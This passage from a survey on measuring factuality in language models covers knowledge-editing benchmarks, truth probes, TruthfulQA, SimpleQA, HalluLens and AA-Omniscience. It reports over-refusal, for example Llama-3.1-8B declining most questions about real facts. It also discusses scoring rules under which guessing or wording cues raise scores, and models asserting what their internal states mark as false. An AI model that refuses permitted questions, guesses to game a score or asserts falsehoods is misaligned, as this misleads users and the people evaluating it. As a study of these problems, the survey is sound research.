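Researchers on editing have responded in different ways. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) says models do worst on two-hop questions, which combine two facts, so it puts the new fact in the prompt and has the model reason step by step. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest category and uses logical rules to carry an edit over to related facts. In Cohen and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL, each claim holds for some methods. Of the reasoning tests, logical generalisation has the lowest accuracy for ROME and MEMIT, but the two kinds of compositionality have the lowest for MEND. *Efficiently Quantifying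 and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) instead examines changes that shouldn't happen, and attributes them to correlations between facts in the model's internal representations.

### Many edits to the same model

Meng and colleagues tested ROME with one edit at a time. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact records and applied the edits in each set to the same model, one after another.

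ROME's edits succeeded almost every time until a breaking point that came anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits in. The efficacy score therefore stayed high before then, while the neighbourhood score fell steadily and the model began to lose earlier edits, even though no two edits in a set concerned the same subject.

A single "disabling edit" caused the collapse. Such edits moved the changed layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as normal edits did. Afterwards, new edits failed, the model forgot nearly all the earlier ones, and it could no longer do simple language tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones.

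*AlphaEdit* is one response to this problem, but as the attempt to reproduce it showed, high efficacy after many edits doesn't guarantee readable text.

### Letting the model write its own answer

Many later papers on editing score the model's output instead of comparing two probabilities, but the testing program gives the model a lot of help. Before the model predicts each token, the program supplies the correct answer up to that point (teacher forcing). It also stops the output at the length of the correct answer and gives credit for each matching token. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets "Wilhelm" wrong, the program still supplies "Wilhelm Conrad" before the model has to produce "Röntgen".

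In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared this with a more realistic test. In that test, the prompt includes task instructions, the model continues from its own words until it stops, and another language model judges the answer. They tested six editing methods on three models. On CounterFact, average success on the edited fact fell from 96.5% to 55.7%.

Results varied widely between methods around that average. GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate lookup table, fell from nearly 100% to about 1%, and WISE, which adds a memory module, also did badly. Without these two, the average under realistic conditions was 78%. A version of ROME that fixes an inconsistency in its code still succeeded in 84% to 88% of cases.

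ROME did much worse on paraphrases. Its success rate was between 42% and 49% under both kinds of scoring, whereas Meng and colleagues had reported a paraphrase score of 96.4% for GPT-2 XL. The models differ, but a more important reason for the gap is probably that the model has to produce the false object here, while the older score requires only that the false object be more probable than the true one.

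Yang and colleagues also changed the scoring one step at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions from QAEdit, a benchmark they built from ordinary question-answering datasets. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The figures are success rates in percent. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
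| Task instructions added | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For every method except GRACE, the largest drop comes from letting the model generate text until it stops on its own. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model gave the expected "April 1st" but then added the false claim that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another repeated the correct answer to a different question, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", over and over. Part of the drop therefore reflects poor control over length rather than factual errors.

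After 1,000 successive edits on QAEdit, FT-M gave the right answer 40.5% of the time under realistic conditions, while the other five methods averaged less than 3%. But FT-M also changed more than 90% of its answers to unrelated questions. GRACE changed none of its unrelated answers, but it gave the edited answers only about 2% of the time.

### Correcting errors that the model makes

CounterFact can't show whether editing corrects factual errors, because each of its records replaces a true answer with a false one. Some datasets insert true facts instead, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that Llama 2 7B correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three of them before any editing.

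HalluEditBench is built from errors that models have made. Its questions come from Wikidata facts on 26 topics. Each of three models got more than 12,000 questions wrong, and about 2,000 of these per model went into the benchmark. In one example, a model still names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, and the edit should change the answer to Jakub Pachocki. Because the benchmark includes only questions the model got wrong, accuracy before editing is zero, and any correct answer afterwards counts as a correction.

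FT-M had scored almost 100% on the three older datasets but corrected only about 60% of these errors in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Yang and colleagues got nearly the same figure (61.1%) with their own questions and the chat version of Llama 2.

GRACE corrected more errors than any other method in HalluEditBench, but only 1.2% of those in Yang and colleagues' test of Llama 2, probably because the two studies worded their prompts differently. GRACE looks up stored answers, and HalluEditBench measures corrections with the same questions that had exposed the errors. When task instructions are added, the lookup mostly fails, as the table above shows for Llama 3. This explanation also fits HalluEditBench's own tests with other wordings, where models edited with GRACE were less accurate than the unedited models.

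The unedited models answered some of the reworded questions correctly, even though they had got every original question wrong. Huang and colleagues conclude that whether a model hallucinates depends on how the question is asked. But selection exaggerates this effect. If a benchmark keeps only questions a model got wrong, a model whose answers vary will often do better on a second attempt. Some of the new questions were also yes-or-no or multiple-choice, where guessing helps.

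Most methods also made the models worse at questions that build on the corrected fact, such as where OpenAI's chief scientist was born. As in Cohen and colleagues' tests, putting the new fact in the prompt was the exception, though it helped only slightly. When the user insisted that the corrected answer was wrong, models relying on the prompt or on GRACE often gave it up, whereas Llama 3 and Mistral edited with ROME or MEMIT mostly kept it.

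### Right answers without knowledge

The efficacy scores of unedited models can serve as a test of knowledge, but only if a model prefers the true object because it knows the fact. It may have another reason. Asked to complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model can answer "Sweden" because it has learned where the author was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. With *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) set out to separate three cases:

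- Exact recall: the model has memorised the fact.
- Heuristics: it relies on a clue such as a name, or on the usual answer to that kind of sentence.
- Guesswork: it gives an answer of the right type but has no stable preference, so the answer changes with the wording.

One filter detects name clues by asking the model in which city or country the subject's name is common and checking whether the answer is the same. Another detects habitual answers by replacing the subject with a word such as "he" or "it". If the model is likely to complete "It is the capital city of" with "Japan", then its correct answer of "Japan" for Tokyo is weak evidence of knowledge. A third filter looks for answers that overlap with the subject's name. Models are also assumed to be unlikely to have memorised facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few views.

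Clues in the prompt are strong enough that GPT-2 XL names a country of citizenship even for invented people. It gave Japan for "Hirashima Hideyoshi". It gave Canada for "Balo Windhair", apparently because Canada is its usual completion for that sentence.

Saynova and colleagues then examined 1,209 CounterFact statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They classed 510 as probably completed by heuristics and 478 as exact recall. In a separate count, 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. Some of the 478 may be lucky guesses, because identifying guesses requires several wordings of each statement and this set has only one. Some of the 510 may be real recall, because the filters detect only that a clue was available. For example, a model may well know where Astrid Lindgren was born and also associate her name with Sweden.

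If GPT-2 XL often relies on such clues, the earlier estimate that it had learned 55.6% of CounterFact's facts is too high.

The distinction also affects research on where models store facts. Meng and colleagues traced correct completions mainly to the middle layers. When Saynova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for each kind of completion, only exact recall showed this pattern clearly. The pattern also appeared in a mixed set where only a third of the examples were exact recall, so averaging over correct answers can make a mechanism look general when it applies to a minority of them.

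### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

Researchers also put CounterFact's false statements in the prompt, without editing the model, and test whether the model repeats the false statement or gives the answer it learned in training. This test is similar to the one with blue strawberries, but uses a sentence instead of a picture.

Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, include such a test in a benchmark of how models use supplied text. Their "CounterFact" isn't the original set. They started with facts that a model called Pythia 6.9B had memorised, then made false versions in the way Meng and colleagues had. Each question comes with a true statement, a false one or an irrelevant one. An answer scores 1 in these cases:

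- With a true or false statement, the model gives the answer in the statement.
- With an irrelevant statement, it gives the same answer as it did without any statement.

A model therefore gets full marks if it reads that Barack Obama was born in France and completes the next sentence with "France". Averaged over true and false statements, Pythia scored 78.3% without help and 99.8% with a better prompt. One version of Qwen 2.5 32B scored 60.3% in a set-up where the model checks whether the text is relevant and whether its answer agrees with the text. If it always repeated the true statements, it repeated only about 21% of the false ones, so it would have asserted far fewer falsehoods than Pythia despite its much lower score.

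Ignoring the prompt isn't always truthful either. Hagström and colleagues want models to use supplied text because it may be newer than the training data. If the text reports that a footballer has changed clubs since then, a model that repeats its stored answer will be wrong. If someone has planted the text to mislead, the stored answer is true. And if the user asks what the text says, "France" is correct whatever the facts are. A score that always rewards answers that follow the prompt, or always rewards answers from stored knowledge, can't measure truthfulness across these cases.

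Hagström and colleagues report that larger models generally do worse on this dataset and suggest that they rely more on what they have learned. Their correlations support an effect of stored knowledge better than an effect of size. Among the Qwen models, following the false statement had essentially no correlation with size (−0.01) but a correlation of −0.44 with the strength of the stored answer, measured by the model's confidence in it without any statement.

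Methods that raised scores on CounterFact's false statements to nearly 100% gave no comparable improvement on questions with real Wikipedia passages or on fact-checking with evidence from the web. A model can copy an answer much more easily from one short sentence that names the wrong place than from a long passage, so success on CounterFact is weak evidence that it will use real documents well.

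### Classifying statements from internal states

CounterFact gives a true and a false object for each subject, so it is also a convenient source of labelled statements. A researcher can feed a model "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The Space Needle is in Paris", record the model's internal state after each, and train a classifier on these states to tell true statements from false ones.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used such data to study how models represent truth. One of their classifiers, the mass-mean probe, needs hardly any training. It is based on the difference between two averages:

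direction = average state for true statements − average state for false statements.

A statement counts as true if its state lies far enough along this direction. Marks and Tegmark conclude that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, meaning that a single direction separates true from false. Their evidence includes experiments that change the internal states. These experiments are stronger evidence than classification accuracy alone because they show that the information affects the model's output.

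Accuracy on CounterFact statements alone would be less convincing, because the true statements are usually also more familiar. "Space Needle" occurs with "Seattle" far more often than with "Paris", so a classifier could succeed by detecting common word pairs. Negated statements help to show whether a classifier is detecting truth or familiarity. "The Space Needle is not in Paris" is true but contains the unfamiliar pair, so a classifier that had learned only familiarity would tend to call it false.

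Even a classifier that tracks truth doesn't predict what the model will assert. It reads the model's internal state while the model processes someone else's statement, whereas the model's answer depends on the question, the instructions and the choice of each word. A model could represent "Obama was born in France" as false and still write it because of the prompt. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar gap between internal states and answers using a classifier they trained.

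Such a disagreement is useful in honesty tests because a model that asserts what its internal state marks as false may not believe what it says. But the classifier could also be wrong, especially if the statement is unlike those in its training data. A tester would need to check the model's answers to neutral questions, as Ren and colleagues do, before calling the model dishonest.

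## Factual questions with graded answers

The tests in this section ask a factual question and grade the model's free-form answer. Unlike methods that read a model's internal state or compare the probabilities of two completions, they test what the model writes in its own words. The model can also say that it doesn't know, and many of the rankings below depend on how each test scores that reply.

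### TruthfulQA: popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. Some people answer these questions falsely because of a misconception, for example about what happens if you wake a sleepwalker. A model that learns by imitating text from the web can pick up popular errors along with the facts, and the benchmark was designed to measure how often it repeats them.

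The best model tested on TruthfulQA answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as would be expected if the false answers come from the training text, which larger models imitate more closely. The models were GPT-3 and its contemporaries. Developers have since added training stages that reduce common misconceptions, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

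TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice form, which most later papers use because OpenAI has withdrawn the model behind the original automatic judge. In the usual version, the model's choice is the option with the highest total log probability. This compares completions, as FACTOR does, instead of grading an answer. Bang and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-405B's errors and found that more than 200 of the answers scored as wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. For example, the benchmark's answer to who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" is that nobody knows. Llama's answer, that people often attribute the phrase to Freud without solid evidence, was scored as wrong although it is at least as good.

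A model can also guess some of the answers from the wording of the options. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree, a short series of checks on the wording, could in theory choose correctly 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. One clue is that true answers often contradict a popular belief. According to *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

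Even that clue alone is useful. Suppose a program sees one true and one false answer and picks the one that opens with a negation, tossing a coin if both or neither do. If negations occur independently in the two answers, it is right with probability

0.25 × 0.94 + ½ × (0.25 × 0.06 + 0.75 × 0.94) = 0.595.

Lin and colleagues responded with a two-option version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. They picked each false answer by hand to express the misconception and, where they could, kept it similar to the true answer in format and length. Their evaluations in 2021 and 2022 had suggested that models made little use of clues like format and length, though they accept that newer models might. The decision tree therefore shows how a model could score highly without knowing the facts, but not that any particular model did.

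### SimpleQA: short questions and three grades

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have one short, undisputed answer. An example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). One person wrote each question and its answer and gave a source, and a second person answered the question independently. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched.

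The question writers also saw replies from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. As with DASH-B, this selection makes error rates much higher than in everyday use.

To check the labels, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Fifteen of these were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the third person's. The other 28 came from real problems in the benchmark, such as a question about the distance between two cities that didn't say whether it meant by road or by air. Wei and colleagues estimate the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

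ChatGPT compares each reply with the label and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with only two of the grades. They combine the counts into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions not attempted,

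F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

The results below are percentages.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 |

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have nearly the same F-score, but GPT-4o mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers. An abstention adds one to the F-score's denominator and a wrong answer adds two, so abstaining lowers the score only slightly less than answering wrongly.

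Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score rewards a model for guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. By their own formula, guessing pays at much lower confidence than that. Suppose a model has one more question to answer and a probability p of getting it right. Guessing raises its expected F-score if

(2c + 2p) / (2c + 2i + n + 2) > 2c / (2c + 2i + n + 1),

which simplifies to p > c / (2c + 2i + n + 1), or about half the current F-score. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, would gain on average by guessing whenever it was more than about 19% sure.

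A model can abstain at the right times only if it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the more confident answers were correct more often, but stated confidence was consistently higher than accuracy. Asking each question 100 times gave a better measure of confidence. For o1-preview, the share of attempts that gave its most common answer roughly equaled the probability that this answer was correct.

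### What SimpleQA Verified changed

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google, 2025) found that many SimpleQA questions were near-duplicates, probably because some question writers had reused a formula. For example, 119 asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
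| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning or wording | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI developers' crawlers | 1,855 |
| Balance the types of answer and the topics | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Keep the hardest | 1,000 |

The check for ambiguity and conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or about 12%, although Wei and colleagues had estimated an error rate of only 3%. Both figures may be right, because when Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions in the earlier steps, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Questions that models get wrong tend to include a larger share of bad labels, as PaliGemma's recorded errors on POPE did.

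The new grader also accepts a range for numerical answers. The reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 is counted as correct. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4. Keeping only the hardest questions then lowered the score to 55.6, close to the model's 55.1 on the original set.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, ahead of GPT-5, which scored 52.3. Selecting questions by difficulty may have affected some of the comparisons among lower-ranked models. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. GPT-4o was one of the three models whose errors guided the selection, and the two Claude models are closely related to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is related to the third, scored only 1.4 points lower, a drop that was not statistically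 significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro also led on the original set, so the selection doesn't explain its first place.

Here too, the F-score penalizes wrong answers only weakly, so GPT-4o scored higher than Claude Opus 4 (34.9 to 28.3) despite answering 62.6% of the questions wrong, compared with 16.3% for Opus 4. Opus 4 declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. It got 54.1% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 35.5% for GPT-4o.

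The revised grader scores only the part of a reply that answers the question, so a reply that names the right governor but invents a detail about his career still counts as correct. Haas and colleagues also found that models with search tools score almost perfectly, so the benchmark measures a model's factual recall, not the accuracy of a chatbot with web search.

Most SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts that few people would ask about. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes FACTS Parametric, a similar test without search tools whose questions reflect the interests of many users. The test keeps only questions that are difficult for models and have answers supported by Wikipedia.

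### HalluLens: real facts and invented names

PreciseWikiQA, the short-answer task in HalluLens, tests for extrinsic hallucination with questions based on Wikipedia. A language model writes 5,000 new questions and answers for each run, which makes it hard for developers to train on the test. The researchers checked a sample of the generated answers and found that 97.2% were correct.

The facts should be in the training data, so the task counts declining to answer as a fault, called a false refusal. The hallucination rate is the share of attempted answers that are wrong or that the judge cannot verify.

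A separate task asks about things that don't exist, so the correct response is to abstain. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, a program mixes parts of real names and checks a database to confirm that the result is new. One question asks about the animal *Penapis lusitanica*. For businesses, events and products, language models invent the names and a web search confirms that nothing matches. The false acceptance rate is the share of questions for which the model treats the invented thing as real. The table gives the results of both tasks as percentages, with the false acceptance rate averaged over the two kinds of name.

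| Model | False refusals | Wrong when attempted | Correct, of all questions | Invented names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0 | 37.3 | 30.1 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 81.2 | 17.3 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 13.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B rarely accepts an invented name, but it also declines most questions about real facts. It may decline often whether or not it can tell real things from invented ones. A model that declined every question would score perfectly on invented names, so that score needs to be read alongside the false refusals. The Gemma models have a similar problem, since they refuse all questions about medicines, including real ones.

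Most models accepted invented species and medicines much more often than invented businesses, events and products. For GPT-4o, the rates were 65.9% and 18.7%. A plausible reason is that a mixed Latin name looks just like the name of one of the many real but obscure species.

Attempting more questions can increase both correct and wrong answers. Out of 100 questions about real facts, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 32 more than Llama-3.1-70B, giving 10 more correct answers and 22 more wrong ones. Counting only correct answers therefore favors Llama-3.3-70B, even though it produced many more falsehoods.

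### Why counting right answers rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks push developers towards models that are more willing to answer when unsure. Its opening example is a prompt that asks for Kalai's birthday, but only if the model knows it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero. A model with probability p of being right expects p points from answering and none from abstaining, so it should always answer. A random guess at a day of the year has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over thousands of such questions a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains.

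With a penalty of k points for each wrong answer, the expected score from answering becomes

p − (1 − p)k,

which is above zero only if p > k / (1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets k = t / (1 − t). The table gives the expected score from answering.

| Probability of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
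|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Abstaining always scores zero, so the best policy is to answer wherever the entry is positive. A model that is 80% sure should answer under a penalty of 3 and abstain under a penalty of 9. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

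Which of the two Llama models scores higher on this task also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, Llama-3.3-70B leads by 39.8 to 30.1. With a penalty of 1, Llama-3.1-70B leads by about 12 to 0. They tie at a penalty of about 0.44, so the older Llama-3.1-70B scores higher even when a wrong answer loses only half as much as a correct one earns.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but perhaps less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination. They don't think more hallucination tests will help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They want existing benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state in the instructions the confidence threshold above which a model should answer. A tester can then raise the threshold and check whether the model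 abstains more often.

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model would produce false answers even before any benchmark influences it. Some facts, like birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn, so it has to memorise them one by one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, they expect a model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays after its first stage of training. The result assumes that the model's probabilities fit the training text well. Hallucination is still avoidable, since a model that always said "I don't know" would never state a false date.

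The arithmetic showing that guessing raises scores is hard to dispute. The claim that benchmarks are why hallucinations persist is less certain. It also assumes that developers train and choose models for these scores, and the case for that is mostly an analogy with students taking exams. Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified and GPT-4o declined 3.0%, although their developers compete on many of the same leaderboards. Developers evidently have some freedom to make a model abstain, even if that lowers its score.

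### AA-Omniscience: accuracy, net score and hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models have no search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

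Another language model grades each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). A partially correct answer is accurate but not at the right level of detail, such as "25" when the label is 24.8. The benchmark has three measures:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100 and has a penalty of 1, so a model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues would recommend stating this threshold in the instructions, but the instructions don't include it. A model that followed them literally might answer only when it was much more confident than that, and lose points by abstaining too often.

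On 1 November 2026, a different model led on each of the three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%). The table compares Fable 5.1 and Carbon. The benchmark's page gives accuracy and net score for Fable 5.1, and net score and hallucination rate for Carbon. The other figures in the table are calculated from these using the formulas, and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

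| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Incorrect | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partially correct or not attempted | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Accuracy counts only the correct answers, while the net score also subtracts the wrong ones, which puts Carbon eight points ahead. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.5, and at that level the two models would be almost tied, at about 57 for Fable 5.1 and 56 for Carbon. The choice therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 may be more useful to a lawyer who looks up every reference anyway, while someone who can't check the answers would be better off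 with Carbon.

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 69% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. HalluLens uses the same name for the share of attempted answers that are wrong. The two rates can rank models in opposite orders, as in this invented example with 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 20 |
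| Incorrect | 10 | 20 |
| Not attempted | 10 | 60 |
| Hallucination rate, AA-Omniscience | 50% | 25% |
| Hallucination rate, HalluLens | 11% | 50% |

Model A states half as many falsehoods as Model B, but its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is twice as high because the rate covers only questions a model fails to answer correctly, and Model A has few of these. The rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer. The share of all questions answered incorrectly is a better measure of how often a user will read something false.

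A model with a low hallucination rate can also have modest knowledge. Argon's hallucination rate was 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46. Its accuracy therefore can't have been above about 49%.

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, so GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly and Grok 4 about 39%.

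The rise from 4.8 to 54 is not an exact measure of progress, because the later scores come from a revised question set. The revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so it can't have caused the rise. Developers could train on the questions that Artificial Analysis publishes, but there is little sign that this has distorted the results. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

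A single net score doesn't show differences between subjects. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Jackson and colleagues also warn that having GPT-5 write all the questions could favour models from the same family.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

A request for a biography has no single correct answer, and a reply can mix true and false statements. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a reply into small claims and measures the share that a reference source supports. FaithScore applies the same idea to images.

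Suppose a model writes this about an invented person: "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala in 1911. She catalogued the mosses of Lapland, won a royal medal in 1954 and played the cello." A checker compares this passage with an encyclopedia entry, which is also invented.

| Claim | Encyclopedia entry | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| She was Swedish | Swedish | Yes |
| She was a botanist | Botanist | Yes |
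| She was born in Uppsala | Born in Lund | No |
| She was born in 1911 | Born in 1911 | Yes |
| She catalogued the mosses of Lapland | Published a catalogue of them | Yes |
| She won a royal medal | Won a royal medal | Yes |
| She won it in 1954 | Won it in 1958 | No |
| She played the cello | Not mentioned | No |

Five of the eight claims have support, so the precision is 62.5%. The claim about the cello counts against the model even though it may be true, because the entry doesn't mention it. A broader source would reduce this problem. SAFE, a method from 2024, searches the web for evidence, whereas HalluLens uses only Wikipedia in its long-answer task, LongWiki, because the task is meant to measure agreement with the training data.

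Precision alone rewards a model for saying little, just as CHAIR does with captions. "Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist" would score 100%. SAFE therefore adds a recall measure based on a target number of supported claims, K. With S supported claims out of N in total,

Precision = S / N

Recall@K = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = the harmonic mean of the two.

For the invented biography and two alternatives, with K = 10, the results are:

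| Version | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall@10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three words of description only | 2 | 2 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Biography above | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 50% | 55.6% |
| Long version | 20 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |

The long version has the highest F1@10 although half of its claims lack support. Until a text reaches K supported claims, its F1@K equals 2S / (K + N), where S is the number of supported claims and N is the total number of claims. Adding another claim then raises the expected score if its probability of being supported is more than half the current F1@K, the same threshold as for guessing on SimpleQA. Including recall therefore corrects the metric's bias toward short answers but also rewards padding.

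On LongWiki, where K is 32, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet both had an F1 of 58.5%, but they differed in how much they wrote and what share of it was right. Haiku had higher precision (65.2% against 57.0%) and lower recall (59.0% against 65.0%). GPT-4o led on both measures, with a precision of 71.0% and a recall of 84.9%.

Each automatic step can introduce errors. A program may split a sentence badly, retrieve an article about someone else with the same name, or miss the passage that supports a claim. LongWiki checks each claim against only the five passages that match it best. Llama-3.1-405B extracts and judges the claims, and it is also one of the models tested, ranking second to GPT-4o. Like LLaVA-1.5 in FaithScore, it may mark its own mistakes as correct, although the passages should make this less likely.

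Judge errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones, close to the 95.6% that Bang and colleagues measured for their judge of short answers. If 90% of the claims in a text were true, its measured precision would be 86%, and about a third of the claims the judge rejected would be true. If 99% were true, the measured precision would be 94%, and more than four-fifths of the rejected claims would be true.

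## Whether the scores indicate truthfulness

Anyone who concludes from a benchmark score that a model is truthful relies on four premises:

1. The labels are right, and the grader applies them correctly.
2. The test items resemble what people ask the model.
3. A model that does well in the test's format also does well in its ordinary output.
4. Wrong answers come from a tendency to state falsehoods, rather than from poor vision or missing knowledge.

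CounterFact scores do not indicate truthfulness, regardless of these premises, because a high score means that an edit has made false statements more probable. The other tests meet some premises better than others, and more realistic tests are usually harder to grade.

The fourth premise matters because the cause of a false statement affects how the model will behave on other tasks. A model that misreads blurred photographs may still be reliable on text, but one that answers every question will state falsehoods on any task where it lacks the information to answer correctly.

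### Labels and graders

Neuhaus and Hein found that 14.5% of POPE's questions had wrong or ambiguous labels, but anyone can check these labels against the pictures and correct them. When a model gives a free-form answer, another language model usually grades it, and the grader's mistakes are harder to find.

*The FACTS Leaderboard*, a suite of four tests from Google, includes about 1,500 questions about images. People list the facts that a good answer to each question must contain. A program then checks whether a model's answer covers those facts and whether anything in it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. Google compared the program's results with human reviewers' judgements. The program caught 78.3% of the contradictions that people found, but people agreed with only 63.4% of the contradictions it reported. At those rates it would report nearly a quarter more contradictions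 than people do. The ranking of models could still be right if the program makes the same mistakes with all of them.

### Errors in ChatGPT's answers

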